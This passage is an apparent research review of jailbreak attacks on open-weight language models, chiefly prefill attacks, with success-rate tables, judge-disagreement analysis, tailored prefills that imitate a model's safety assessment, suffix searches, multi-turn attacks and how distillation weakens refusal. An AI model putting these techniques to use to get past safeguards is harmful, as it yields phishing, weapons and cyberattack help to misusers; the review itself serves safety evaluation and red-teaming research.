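P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K
```

With p at 5%, at least one of five tries succeeds 23% of the time, and at least one of 115 tries succeeds 99.7% of the time. Making 115 tries is realistic, since Struppek and colleagues used that many per request, with five versions of each of their 23 kinds of prefill.

Real tries are rarely independent in this sense, because models answer some requests much more readily than others. Suppose a model complies 5% of the time on average. If every request has a 5% chance of success on each try, 115 tries per request will get a harmful answer to nearly all of them. If the model always complies with 5% of requests and never with the rest, 115 tries per request will get answers to the same 5% as a single try.

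Arena's results fall between these extremes. Its 15 models complied in about 15% of runs on average, and in at least one of five runs for 28.8% of requests. If the runs were independent, the second figure would be about 56%. Differences between the models account for some of the gap, but it also appears within a single model. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, the most compliant of the 15, complied in 44.2% of runs and in at least one of five runs for 68.3% of requests, compared with about 95% if its runs were independent.

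Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake, so a judge that is accurate enough for single answers can be far too inaccurate for the best of 115. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, 115 tries will produce at least one false success for about 69% of requests.

### Best-strategy and any-strategy rates

Struppek and colleagues report two success rates. For both, a strategy (one kind of prefill) succeeds on a request if any of its five versions works. The best-strategy rate is the highest success rate of any single strategy across all requests. The any-strategy rate is the share of requests on which at least one of the 23 strategies succeeds.

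If one strategy works on 60 of 100 requests, another works on 50, and 30 requests are in both groups, the best-strategy rate is 60% and the any-strategy rate is 80%. The best-strategy rate describes an attacker who already knows which kind of prefill works best on the model and makes five tries. The any-strategy rate describes an attacker who is willing to go through the whole list and can recognise a good answer. Recognising one is fairly easy for phishing, since the attacker can read the emails, but someone asking for unfamiliar chemistry may not know which of several answers is right.

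A fair baseline needs as many tries without the attack as with it. Otherwise, successes that come from repeated tries would be counted as effects of the prefill. Struppek and colleagues also sent each plain request 115 times, and divided the answers into 23 groups of five to get a baseline for the best-strategy rate. These repeats were necessary because DeepSeek-R1, one of the large models, gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the plain requests.

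Repeating a request can also raise the measured success rate against small models. Nguyen and colleagues first sent Llama 2-7B each of the 50 plain requests once, and the success rate was 0% under all three of their judges. They then sent every request 100 times, at the default randomness setting of the local tool Ollama. The rate rose to 50% under the Qwen3 judge and 100% under keyword matching. Some of the answers were incoherent text containing words from the request. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the rate at about 42%, so repetition alone probably got real harmful answers to a substantial share of the requests.

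The number of tries can change which attack looks stronger. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first gave nested fiction one try and gave repeated rewording five separate searches of up to five rounds each. Rewording had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for fiction. When they gave fiction five tries and rewording a single search of up to five rounds, fiction had a success rate of 66%, compared with 16% for rewording. The second test also changed how rewording searched, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

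Some testers report the attempt limit with the score. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance of a break "within one attempt" in its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Others measure the attacker's costs. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models, and two of them broke for under $300 each, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Cost is a less useful measure for prefill attacks on a small downloaded model, because each extra attempt costs almost nothing.

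### Harmful reasoning followed by a refusal

A reasoning model can write harmful instructions in its chain of thought and then refuse in its final answer. Struppek and colleagues often saw this when they placed prefills at the start of the chain of thought in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, and they counted these cases as successful attacks. In the examples they read, the harmful material was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or working code.

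For a downloaded model, harmful content in the reasoning should count as a successful attack even if the final answer is a refusal, since the person running the model can read everything it generates. A hosted service that hides the reasoning would show its users only the refusal. A study would be most useful if it reported success rates both with and without the reasoning, because judging only final answers would understate what an attacker with the weights can get, and judging everything would overstate the risk from an app that hides the reasoning.

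Agents raise a similar problem because they can act before they refuse. In 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, a model took some action before refusing. A judge given only the last message would miss that action.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but no practical use. Tests of over-refusal therefore measure how often a model rejects harmless requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* has 450 prompts that pair harmless requests that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes. A request to explain how to recognise a fake bank email shares most of its vocabulary with a request to write one, and a model that reacts mainly to the words will refuse both. FORTRESS, a test described by Scale Labs, also pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one. A panel of judge models grades the answers by criteria written for each request.

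The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, combines the two kinds of error in one score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), it is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. It draws on five tests, including versions of FORTRESS and OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. The company developed another of the five itself to test whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques.

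A score that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones can hide large differences in safety. Suppose the refusal rate counts for two-thirds of the score and the answer rate for one-third (these weights are invented). A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones scores 83. A model that refuses 80% and answers 90% also scores 83, although it complies with four times as many harmful requests. Anyone worried about misuse also needs the separate refusal rate.

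Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers, to simulate how a motivated attacker could use each model. A proprietary model's score can therefore reflect its developer's filters as well as its training, so the index is a poor way to compare safety tuning between the two groups. However, the local test matches the conditions in which someone would misuse a small downloaded model.

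## How often prefills succeed on current open-weight models

An attacker who can try many different prefills gets harmful answers to most requests from nearly every small open-weight model that researchers have tested. The broadest evidence comes from Struppek and colleagues, whose tests included 14 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. At least one prefill strategy worked for 70% to 98% of the main set of requests, depending on the model, and for at least 85% on all but one model. A single kind of prefill works less often, especially against models that reason before they answer.

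### The largest test

The study appeared in February 2026 and covers 50 models from six developers. The models are from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 and 4, and gpt-oss families, along with Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.7. They range from 0.6 billion parameters to about 1 trillion for Kimi-K2-Thinking. Each model wrote about 20,600 answers with prefills, using 115 prefills for each of the 179 ClearHarm requests, and as many answers without prefills. An answer counted only if two judge models, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard, both accepted it.

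The main comparison covered six large, recent models. Without prefills, sending each request 115 times produced at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests with DeepSeek-R1 but to fewer than 1% with Qwen3-Next Thinking. With prefills, the best single strategy succeeded on 74% to 96% of requests for the other five models and on 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. When a request counted as a success if any strategy worked, the rates were at least 96% for those five and 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. These rates are about as high as those the researchers got from versions of three models that had already been modified not to refuse.

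Neither Gemma nor Phi was among the targets, although the test of Gemma 4 E4B by Yang and colleagues points the same way.

### Models of 8 billion parameters or fewer

The study's main text mostly covers large models, but the appendix has results for the small ones, some of which are in the table. In each cell, the first figure is the success rate without a prefill and the second is the rate with one. "Best" is the best-strategy rate, which allows five tries per request, and "any" is the any-strategy rate, which allows 115. For the reasoning models, the prefill is at the start of the reasoning.

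| Model | ClearHarm, best | ClearHarm, any | StrongREJECT, best | StrongREJECT, any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64% → 87% | 89% → 97% | 51% → 82% | 84% → 93% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56% → 94% | 91% → 98% | 34% → 78% | 70% → 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% → 93% | 93% → 98% | 47% → 83% | 81% → 93% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 55% → 82% | 75% → 92% | 55% → 74% | 70% → 89% |
| Qwen3 4B | 14% → 74% | 32% → 92% | 12% → 63% | 19% → 81% |
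| Qwen3 8B | 18% → 69% | 42% → 95% | 14% → 63% | 24% → 84% |
| Qwen3-2507 Instruct 4B | 2% → 77% | 2% → 85% | 2% → 64% | 2% → 77% |
| Qwen3-2507 Thinking 4B | 1% → 26% | 1% → 70% | 11% → 19% | 11% → 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (0528) | 8% → 53% | 15% → 95% | 3% → 39% | 5% → 88% |

The effect of prefilling is clearest in Qwen3-2507 Instruct 4B. This model almost never helped with a plain harmful request, even after 115 tries, but one kind of prefill worked on 77% of ClearHarm requests.

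The Llama models differ because their refusals were weak even without a prefill. Simply asking Llama 3.1 8B the same question 115 times worked on 93% of ClearHarm requests, so an attacker willing to do that hardly needs a prefill. Safety tuning also had not made the Llama models less likely to help with harmful requests than their base versions. With five plain attempts per request, the tuned Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 58% of requests and its base model to 32%, presumably because a base model often fails to answer the question. In Qwen3 8B, tuning did lower the rate, from 42% for the base model to 18% for the tuned one.

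These Llama figures are surprisingly high. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis report that Llama-3.1-8B refused more than 93% of plain AdvBench requests. They gave the model one try per request and always took the most probable next token, while the larger study sampled at random and reported the best of 23 groups of five tries. These differences probably account for much of the gap, but some of it remains unexplained, because ClearHarm's requests are unambiguously harmful and should be easier to refuse.

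On StrongREJECT, the set closer to phishing, best-strategy success rates with a prefill were lower for every model in the table, but they still exceeded 60% for seven of the nine. The set covers many subjects besides fraud, so a model's rate on fraud alone could be much higher or lower.

### Larger models in the same family

Within most model families, size made little difference to how often prefill attacks succeeded. On ClearHarm, the any-strategy rate was 97% for both the 1-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter Llama models. For Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, it ranged from 90% to 98%.

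Larger Llama models refused plain requests more reliably. When each StrongREJECT request was tried 115 times without a prefill, the 1B model gave a harmful answer to 84% of requests and the 405B model to 29%. With prefills, the rates were 93% and 91%, so almost all of the larger model's advantage disappeared. A developer who tested only plain requests would have concluded that scale had made the model much safer.

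The main exception is the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, where the any-strategy rate on ClearHarm rose with size, from 70% at 4 billion parameters to 78% at 30 billion and 84% at 235 billion. Struppek and colleagues suggest that the mixture-of-experts design may be responsible. That seems doubtful, since the two larger Qwen3-2507 Instruct models have the same design and both reached 97%. The explanation more likely involves the judges.

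### Where the two judges disagree

Requiring both judges to accept the same answer makes Qwen3-2507 Thinking 4B look like the most robust small model in the study, with a best-strategy rate of only 26%. The rate is 84% under gpt-oss-safeguard alone and 87% under Qwen3Guard alone. The combined rate is so much lower because the two judges often accepted different answers. The large Qwen3-Next Thinking shows the same pattern, with 88% under one judge, 97% under the other and 32% under both. For Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason before answering, the three figures are 95%, 100% and 93%.

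The gap may come from answers that contain harmful reasoning but end in a refusal. The researchers told gpt-oss-safeguard to count harmful instructions even if a refusal follows, while Qwen3Guard applied its own fixed categories. They did not test this explanation. Whatever causes the gap would also explain most of the size trend in the Thinking family, because the any-strategy rates for the three sizes are 93%, 97% and 97% under gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

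Struppek and colleagues describe the two-judge figure as a conservative lower bound, and for reasoning models it may be far below the true rate. They read some of the answers and found a few judging errors in both directions, but did not think these affected the overall trends. For a model that the judges disagree on as much as Qwen3-2507 Thinking 4B, a larger sample of human labels would be more useful than a third judge model.

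### Strong and weak prefills

The 23 strategies varied widely in how often they succeeded. An affirmation that named the request succeeded more than twice as often as a generic one, but three other kinds of prefill did better. Averaged over the six large models, a fake system message approving the request succeeded on 73.7% of requests, an invented scholarly citation on the topic on 67.5%, and an announcement that step-by-step instructions follow on 67.3%.

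The strong prefills all refer to the subject of the request, and most also begin a recognisable kind of document. A refusal is still a fairly natural next sentence after a general promise to help, but much less so after the opening of a set of instructions or the subject line of a fake bank notice. Claiming a legitimate purpose was among the weakest strategies, perhaps because it gives the model a reason to comply without starting the answer. Prefills that garbled the text, for example by reversing words or splitting them with punctuation, also did badly. Garbling can hide a forbidden word from a filter, but there was no filter here, and the broken text gave the model less to continue.

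Some strategies worked mainly on particular models. For example, a non-English affirmation was effective on gpt-oss and Kimi-K2-Thinking. Small changes in layout can also matter. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tested a standard affirmative sentence and two variants that changed only its punctuation and formatting or styled it as a title. On Qwen3-8B, the standard sentence succeeded on 61% of requests and one of the variants on 98%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the standard sentence and that same variant each succeeded on about 75%, and trying all three prefills raised the rate to 90%.

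One possible reason is that a model is more likely to continue a prefill that resembles its own style. None of the three models tested normally begins an answer with the first word of the standard sentence, even when the request is harmless. A developer who tests a defence only against that sentence could therefore badly overestimate how well the defence works.

Gemma-7B, the third model, resisted all the variants, which had a combined success rate of 22% against it. It often continued from the prefilled opening and then switched to a refusal, sometimes mid-answer and with little coherence. The researchers saw this in all three models, most often in Gemma and least often in Qwen. Safety tuning usually fails to teach this kind of recovery, and they have no definitive explanation for why Gemma-7B has it. The model dates from 2024, and the result for Gemma 4 E4B suggests that its successors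 do not recover this way.

The requests came from AdvBench, and the first 100 seem to have been representative, since the combined rates on the full set of 520 were 27% for Gemma-7B and 88% for Llama-3.1-8B. The judge, Gemma 3 27B, classified answers as compliance or refusal without scoring how useful they were, which is a looser standard than the larger study's. An earlier judge, Llama-3.1-8B, too often labeled answers as refusals when the model gave a warning and then complied.

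More elaborate attacks gained little. GCG's search for text to add to each request took about 64 hours on an A100 GPU for 100 requests per model, while the whole prefill experiment took about 7 hours. On Llama and Gemma, GCG did little better than no attack, though the researchers note that their version performed near the bottom of the published range. They also used the same sort of search to optimise a string for the start of the model's answer, which took up to 119 hours across the three models. The resulting prefills succeeded 31% of the time on Gemma-7B, more than any simple prefill, but did worse than the best simple prefill on Llama and Qwen.

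### Prefilling a model that reasons first

Struppek and colleagues tried prefills at the start of the reasoning and, with the reasoning section closed immediately, at the start of the final answer. They also ran the models with the reasoning closed and no prefill, which makes it possible to separate the effect of losing the reasoning from the effect of the prefill. These are the any-strategy rates on ClearHarm, with 115 tries in every column:

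| Model | Reasoning kept, no prefill | Reasoning kept, prefill | Reasoning skipped, no prefill | Reasoning skipped, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4% | 26% | 13% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1% | 25% | 30% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32% | 92% | 16% | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 95% | 17% | 96% |

Much of gpt-oss's refusal behavior seems to depend on its reasoning. Skipping the reasoning raised the attack success rate on the 120B model from 1% to 30%, even though the attacker supplied no words of agreement. With a prefill at the start of the reasoning, the model could still conclude that it should refuse. OpenAI's reinforcement learning on reasoning probably trained it to do so, although the experiment can't confirm this. A prefill in the final answer comes after the point where the model would have decided whether to refuse.

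Qwen3 behaved differently. Without a prefill, the two small models were safer when they skipped the reasoning, probably because their reasoning often contained harmful material that the judges counted. A prefill at the start of the reasoning made them write more of this material. Reasoning gives attacks on these models another place to succeed, so it doesn't necessarily make a small model safer.

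Newer Qwen models are harder to manipulate in this way. Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next largely ignored the marker that should have ended their reasoning and reasoned anyway. This may partly explain why the Thinking versions did comparatively well.

An attacker can also tailor the prefill to the model. gpt-oss-120b resisted general-purpose prefills, but the researchers noticed that it usually starts its reasoning with a short safety assessment. They wrote a prefill that imitated this assessment and concluded that the request was allowed. It succeeded on 92% of requests, even though they left the reasoning stage in place and did not work extensively on the wording. A similar prefill for Qwen3-Next Thinking succeeded on 55% of requests, compared with 32% for the best general strategy, and on 84% when they also cut the reasoning short.

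### What a prefill costs in accuracy

An attack that gets past a refusal is less useful if it also makes the model worse at the task. Struppek and colleagues tested whether prefills have this effect by adding them to harmless questions from MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

When its reasoning was left empty, gpt-oss-120b scored 10 to 54 percentage points below its normal 96.2% on MATH-500 under almost every strategy. The imitation system message lowered the score by 17 points and the invented citation by 38. Losses on GPQA Diamond averaged about 15 points. The tailored prefill, which let the model reason, lowered accuracy by only about 5 points on MATH-500 and 4 on GPQA Diamond. It also produced longer harmful answers, averaging 2,912 tokens compared with 1,754 for the general strategies. Both Qwen3-Next models kept nearly all of their accuracy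 on MATH-500, except under the strategies that garbled the text.

Most of the accuracy loss therefore came from skipping the reasoning rather than from the prefilled words. This loss is an obstacle for someone who needs a long calculation, but probably not for someone who wants a phishing email. The study does not report accuracy for small models, which are less capable to begin with.

Most of the harmful requests were also general questions that needed little reasoning. The researchers expect prefills to work on specialised technical requests too, but the success rate and the quality of the answers could differ. Nobody checked the harmful answers for accuracy, so the share that would work in practice may be well below the reported success rate, especially for small models.

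### Hosted services that reject prefills

A company that hosts its own model can refuse prefills. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended them for purposes such as keeping a character consistent in role-play, but the company has since withdrawn the feature. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that requests with a prefill return an error on both models, as they do on Fable 5, and advises developers to put their instructions in the system prompt instead. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), the change goes back at least to Claude 4.6 and also covers Claude on other companies' clouds.

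OpenAI seems to have taken the same position. Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, quotes an OpenAI engineer who told a developer on OpenAI's forum that the company had no plans to allow prefilling. A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but it suggests that OpenAI left the feature out deliberately.

Rejecting prefills blocks only one route of attack, and hosted services can add other defences. Fable 5.1 also runs safety classifiers that can decline a request. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, and that the testers found no universal jailbreak for either model below an estimated cost of $14,000. The result doesn't show how much of this resistance came from blocking prefills and how much from classifiers and training.

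Dotsinski and Eustratiadis note that several hosting companies do accept prefills, as does vLLM, a program for running models on one's own servers. An attacker may therefore be able to use prefills against an open-weight model without having the hardware to run it.

### The largest open-weight models

In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official service, which accepts prefills. They used requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request without a prefill, but gave harmful answers to 99.6% of them with a prefill that imitated a favourable safety assessment. Under attack, it also kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

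The researchers took about 150 minutes to develop the prefill for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only about 15 minutes to apply a prompt jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. The jailbreak succeeded every time without modification, so blocking prefills would have done little to protect the hosted version.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's publisher, Kimi, calls it a "3T-class" model, meaning it has roughly 3 trillion parameters, several hundred times as many as the small models in the table. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that it complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and with up to 99.4% when they supplied the opening of its answer. The weakness affected every kind of threat they tested.

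They used the same short text for every request. In the February study, most prefills had to mention the subject of the request, so the researchers had a second model write new ones each time. A fixed text removes that step. Once one person finds it, anyone can copy it and use it on any request for as long as copies of the model exist.

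## Prompt jailbreaks and what small size changes

Many small models comply with undisguised harmful requests, and rewording gets past most of the others at least some of the time. When Wang and colleagues gave 59 small models undisguised harmful requests, 22 complied with more than half of them. Parameter count explains little of this variation, because models of about the same size can behave very differently. Some of the least capable models resist elaborate attacks, apparently because they can't follow them.

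### How the attacks work

The simplest prompt jailbreaks are framings written by people, such as a role for the model to play or a story in which a character needs the harmful text. Almost any request fits into the same framing, so people can share one that works. Wang and colleagues used 114 framings that were already in circulation. In *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested DeepInception, which builds a story in several layers and has the model fill it in step by step. They also tried two attacks that disguise the wording of the request. ArtPrompt draws the most incriminating word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and a multilingual attack translates the request into languages that safety tuning covers poorly.

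Other attacks use a second language model to write the prompt. In PAIR, an attacking model proposes a wording, a judge model scores the target's answer from 1 to 10, and the attacking model revises its wording in response. PAP rewrites the request using a persuasion technique. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm that starts from human-written framings, alters them, keeps the variants that work best and alters those again.

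An optimised suffix is a string of text that a search program finds and the attacker adds to the end of a request. It usually looks like gibberish. GCG is the best-known method for finding one, and AutoPrompt, PEZ, GBDA and UAT are variations on the same idea.

Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation, so no single message has to look harmful. Crescendo opens with a harmless general question and moves towards the goal in small steps, each referring back to the model's previous answer. To get a phishing email, an attacker might start by asking how banks word their security notices.

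### Optimised suffixes and the affirmative opening

A suffix search needs a measurable target, and a whole harmful answer is a poor one because the attacker doesn't have it yet. GCG and its relatives aim for a short affirmative opening instead. If x is the request, s the suffix and a_1 to a_k the tokens of the opening, the search looks for the s that maximises

```
log P(a_1, ..., a_k | x + s)
    = sum over i of  log P(a_i | x + s, a_1, ..., a_(i-1))
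```

GCG uses the model's gradients to find promising token swaps, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. Wang and colleagues allowed a 20-token suffix and 500 steps. SimpleAdaptive has the same goal but doesn't use gradients. It puts the request into an elaborate template and randomly changes a suffix to raise the probability of a single affirmative word.

A prefill sets a_1 to a_k directly. Suppose that in the original model from the worked prefill example, a suffix raises the chance of a compliant opening from 2% to 60%. The rate of harmful answers is then 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.01, or about 54%, compared with 90% for a prefill. A suffix could exceed 90% only if it also affected what the model writes after the opening.

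The search also takes a lot of time and memory. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GCG took almost 20 minutes per request on average. Attacking Llama 3.2 1B took about 16 GB of graphics memory, although the model runs in 2.5 GB. Suffixes matter mainly for systems that don't accept prefills, because a suffix found on one model sometimes works on another.

### Fifty-nine small models

Wang and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They asked 70 harmful questions, five in each of 14 categories, both plainly and with each of 11 attacks. They ran each model with its own chat template and without random sampling, and used HarmBench's classifier to judge the answers.

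Averaged over the 12 settings, attack success exceeded 40% for 36 of the models (61.0%). On plain questions alone, it exceeded 50% for 22 of them (37.3%). PAIR was the most effective attack and succeeded more than 60% of the time on most models. The table shows some of the results as percentages, with two larger models from the same study at the top.

| Model | Plain question | PAIR | AutoDAN | SimpleAdaptive | Crescendo | Average of all 12 |
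|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 20 | 73 | 10 | 96 | 46 | 41 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 19 | 76 | 86 | 94 | 40 | 51 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 14 | 37 | 4 | 33 | 54 | 28 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23 | 73 | 49 | 70 | 39 | 41 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21 | 66 | 30 | 47 | 47 | 29 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 76 | 84 | 66 | 80 | 46 | 68 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 23 | 46 | 87 | 93 | 44 | 39 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 13 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 20 |
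| TinyLlama 1.1B v0.2 | 47 | 64 | 1 | 14 | 23 | 26 |
| MobiLlama 1B | 64 | 21 | 20 | 44 | 9 | 39 |
| MobiLlama 0.5B | 53 | 37 | 0 | 36 | 1 | 32 |

The 61% figure is weaker evidence about small models than it seems, because both larger models also average above 40%. The plain questions separate small models from larger ones better, but 21 of the 22 worst models on those questions belong to eight less prominent families, such as TinyLlama, SmolLM and H2O-Danube. TinyLlama accounts for six of them because the study counted seven versions of it separately. No Llama 3.2, Gemma or Phi model complied with more than 27% of plain questions. The newest families in the study date from the first half of 2025, so it doesn't cover Gemma 4 or Qwen3.5.

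An average over 12 settings is also an odd summary of risk. Five of the 12 are gradient-based suffix searches, so that one type of attack has a large influence on the average. A real attacker can use whichever attack works best, and GCG succeeded against Phi-4-mini 59% of the time, although the model's average is 28%.

Yi and colleagues had earlier tested 13 small models and three larger ones with plain requests from five datasets and with five attacks. They found much lower compliance rates than the larger study did. Llama 3.2 1B complied with 2% of their plain requests, compared with 21% in the larger study, and MobiLlama 1B with 21%, compared with 64%. The two studies used different judges and different requests. Yi and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, as their judge. The larger study's 70 questions include requests for legal opinions, health advice and political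 lobbying, which developers may not have trained their models to refuse. Both studies put the same families near the bottom, so the rankings are probably more reliable than the percentages.

### Refusing an attack or failing to follow it

A model may produce nothing harmful because it refuses or because it can't do what the attack asks. The attack success rate is the same in both cases, but only a refusal is evidence of safety tuning.

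MobiLlama 0.5B complied with 53% of plain questions, and none of the 11 attacks did better. Crescendo succeeded 1% of the time and AutoDAN never did. The model probably failed to follow the attack prompts rather than refusing them, since it would make little sense for it to answer plain questions and refuse disguised ones. MobiLlama 1B seems to have the same problem with translated questions. It complied with 64% of the questions in English and with none in Bengali or Swahili, which it doesn't officially support.

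Yi and colleagues read the answers and found that under ArtPrompt and the multilingual attack, TinyLlama, MobileLlama and MobiLlama often produced meaningless phrases unrelated to the prompt, which the judge marked as harmless. Wang and colleagues scored how relevant each answer was to the attacker's goal and found the lowest scores in the model families that seemed most resistant to complex attacks. These scores are weaker evidence than Yi and colleagues' reading of the answers, because a refusal might also score low on relevance.

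TinyLlama v0.2 is less safe than its average suggests. Direct requests, with no jailbreak, succeed 47% of the time with TinyLlama and 21% of the time with Llama 3.2 1B. TinyLlama still has a slightly lower average attack success rate (26% against 29%), mainly because it handles long or complicated prompts poorly.

Gemma 3 270M is harder to classify. It complied with only 13% of plain questions in English but with 34% in Chinese and 39% in Italian. The model can evidently write answers on these subjects that the classifier counts as harmful, so it probably scored low in English at least partly because it refused. Its 0% rates under AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive seem more likely to reflect inability, since the same attacks succeeded 87% and 93% of the time on the 1-billion-parameter version. Testers could check by putting harmless requests into the same framings, since a model that also fails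 to answer those is confused rather than refusing.

An attack can count as successful even when the answer is poor. Wang and colleagues measured how much of each harmful answer consisted of repeated three-word sequences. The share was above 40% for most of the weaker model families and over 80% for Dolly, an early model, but below 5% for the two larger models. One TinyLlama answer to a question about hurting people only repeated generic phrases.

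### Size and capability

Across the 59 models, size had almost no relationship with average attack success. Wang and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures whether models that rank higher on one quantity also rank higher on another. The result was +0.11, which is not statistically significant. That average hides opposite tendencies. These are the correlations for size and for the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

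| Setting | Size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | −0.21 | −0.71 |
| AutoDAN | +0.44 | +0.36 |
| SimpleAdaptive | +0.50 | +0.55 |
| Crescendo | +0.41 | +0.54 |

All of these except the −0.21 are significant after correction for multiple tests. More capable models comply with fewer plain requests, but more of the elaborate attacks succeed on them, presumably because they can follow the instructions in those attacks. In the Qwen3 family, too, compliance with plain questions falls from 36% to 20% as model size increases from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, while SimpleAdaptive's success rate rises from 41% to 96%.

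Yi and colleagues concluded that security gets worse as models shrink, especially under attack, but their results only weakly support this. The average attack success rate was 30% for the seven models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, 33% for the six with 2 to 4 billion, and 25% for the three larger models. Among the Qwen2.5 models they tested, attack success rose with size, from 34% at 0.5 billion parameters to 50% at 3 billion.

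In most model families, by contrast, prefill attacks succeed at about the same rate at every size, probably because a prefill requires much less understanding. The model only has to continue a text that has already begun, which even a very small one can usually do.

A longer context window may also make a model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Phi-3-mini comes in versions that can read 4,000 or 128,000 tokens. AutoDAN's success rate was 17% on the short-context version and 33% on the long-context version, and Crescendo's was 37% and 49%.

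These comparisons are observational, since nobody took one model and changed only its size or its MMLU score. The most capable small models often come from large companies that also do more safety tuning, which could account for much of the −0.71. Models from one family also share data and methods, so the 59 results aren't fully independent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that undisclosed differences in training prevent strict conclusions about causes.

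### Preference training, distillation and quantisation

Some developers publish a model both before and after preference training, which allows a closer comparison. MiniCPM-2B complied with 19% of plain questions after supervised fine-tuning alone and 46% after DPO. For H2O-Danube-1.8B, the rate on plain questions barely changed, but SimpleAdaptive's success rate rose from 39% to 70%. Wang and colleagues report that the DPO versions often began with a refusal and then complied anyway. They suggest that the preference data rewarded helpfulness and contained too few harmful requests. If so, DPO on data with enough refusals might well have the opposite effect. The published versions may also differ in ways besides DPO.

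Distillation, a common way to make small models more capable, trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". If the training examples contain no refusals, the student can learn the teacher's skills without learning to refuse. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models from reasoning text generated by DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter version complied with 27% of their plain questions and the 7-billion-parameter version with 51%. Nearly all of the models' reasoning began with an attempt to work out how to answer. Yi and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model complied with 47% of plain requests, compared with 6% for Llama 3 8B.

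Including safety examples in training seems to make a large difference. Wang and colleagues also tested STAR1-R1-Distill and RealSafe-R1, two 1.5-billion-parameter models distilled from the same teacher family, whose training included reasoning about safety. Their average attack success rates were 6.7% and 1.6%, compared with 28.9% for the ordinary distilled model. These figures don't measure how many harmless requests the two models refuse.

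The best evidence on cause comes from a controlled experiment. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, took three safety-tuned students of 2 to 3 billion parameters and distilled larger models into them using about 15,000 harmless examples. Tests before and after showed what the distillation had done:

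| Student and test | Before | Distilled with chat template | Distilled without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 18% | 31% | 18% |

Harmless training data was therefore enough to weaken refusal, and it did more damage when the examples used the chat template. Budathoki and colleagues think that many harmless conversations in the usual format overwrite the link between that format and refusing. In Gemma, the internal signal that separates harmful from harmless requests changed a lot after distillation with the template and hardly at all without it. However, students trained without the template also improved much less at following instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, without a teacher, also weakened refusal, raising Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench to 53%.

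Distillation can make a model less safe even when it is meant to improve safety. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that student models trained to resist jailbreaks in several languages became less safe, although attacks on the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, succeeded only 3.1% of the time. The paper suggests that the students learned surface features of harmful prompts and magnified the teacher's small flaws.

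Quantisation, which compresses a model, seems to do little harm to safety. This matters because most people who run a model on a laptop or phone use a compressed copy. Yi and colleagues tested three compressed versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and found no clear loss of safety. Wang and colleagues found slight improvements across the Qwen2.5 series. The largest was a 15.9% reduction in attack success, with a method called AWQ. They suggest that compression removes noise that attacks exploit, but compressed models may also just be slightly worse at following attacks. Both studies tested only Qwen2.5 models, so other model families and harsher compression could give different results.

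### Filters, reminders and adversarial training

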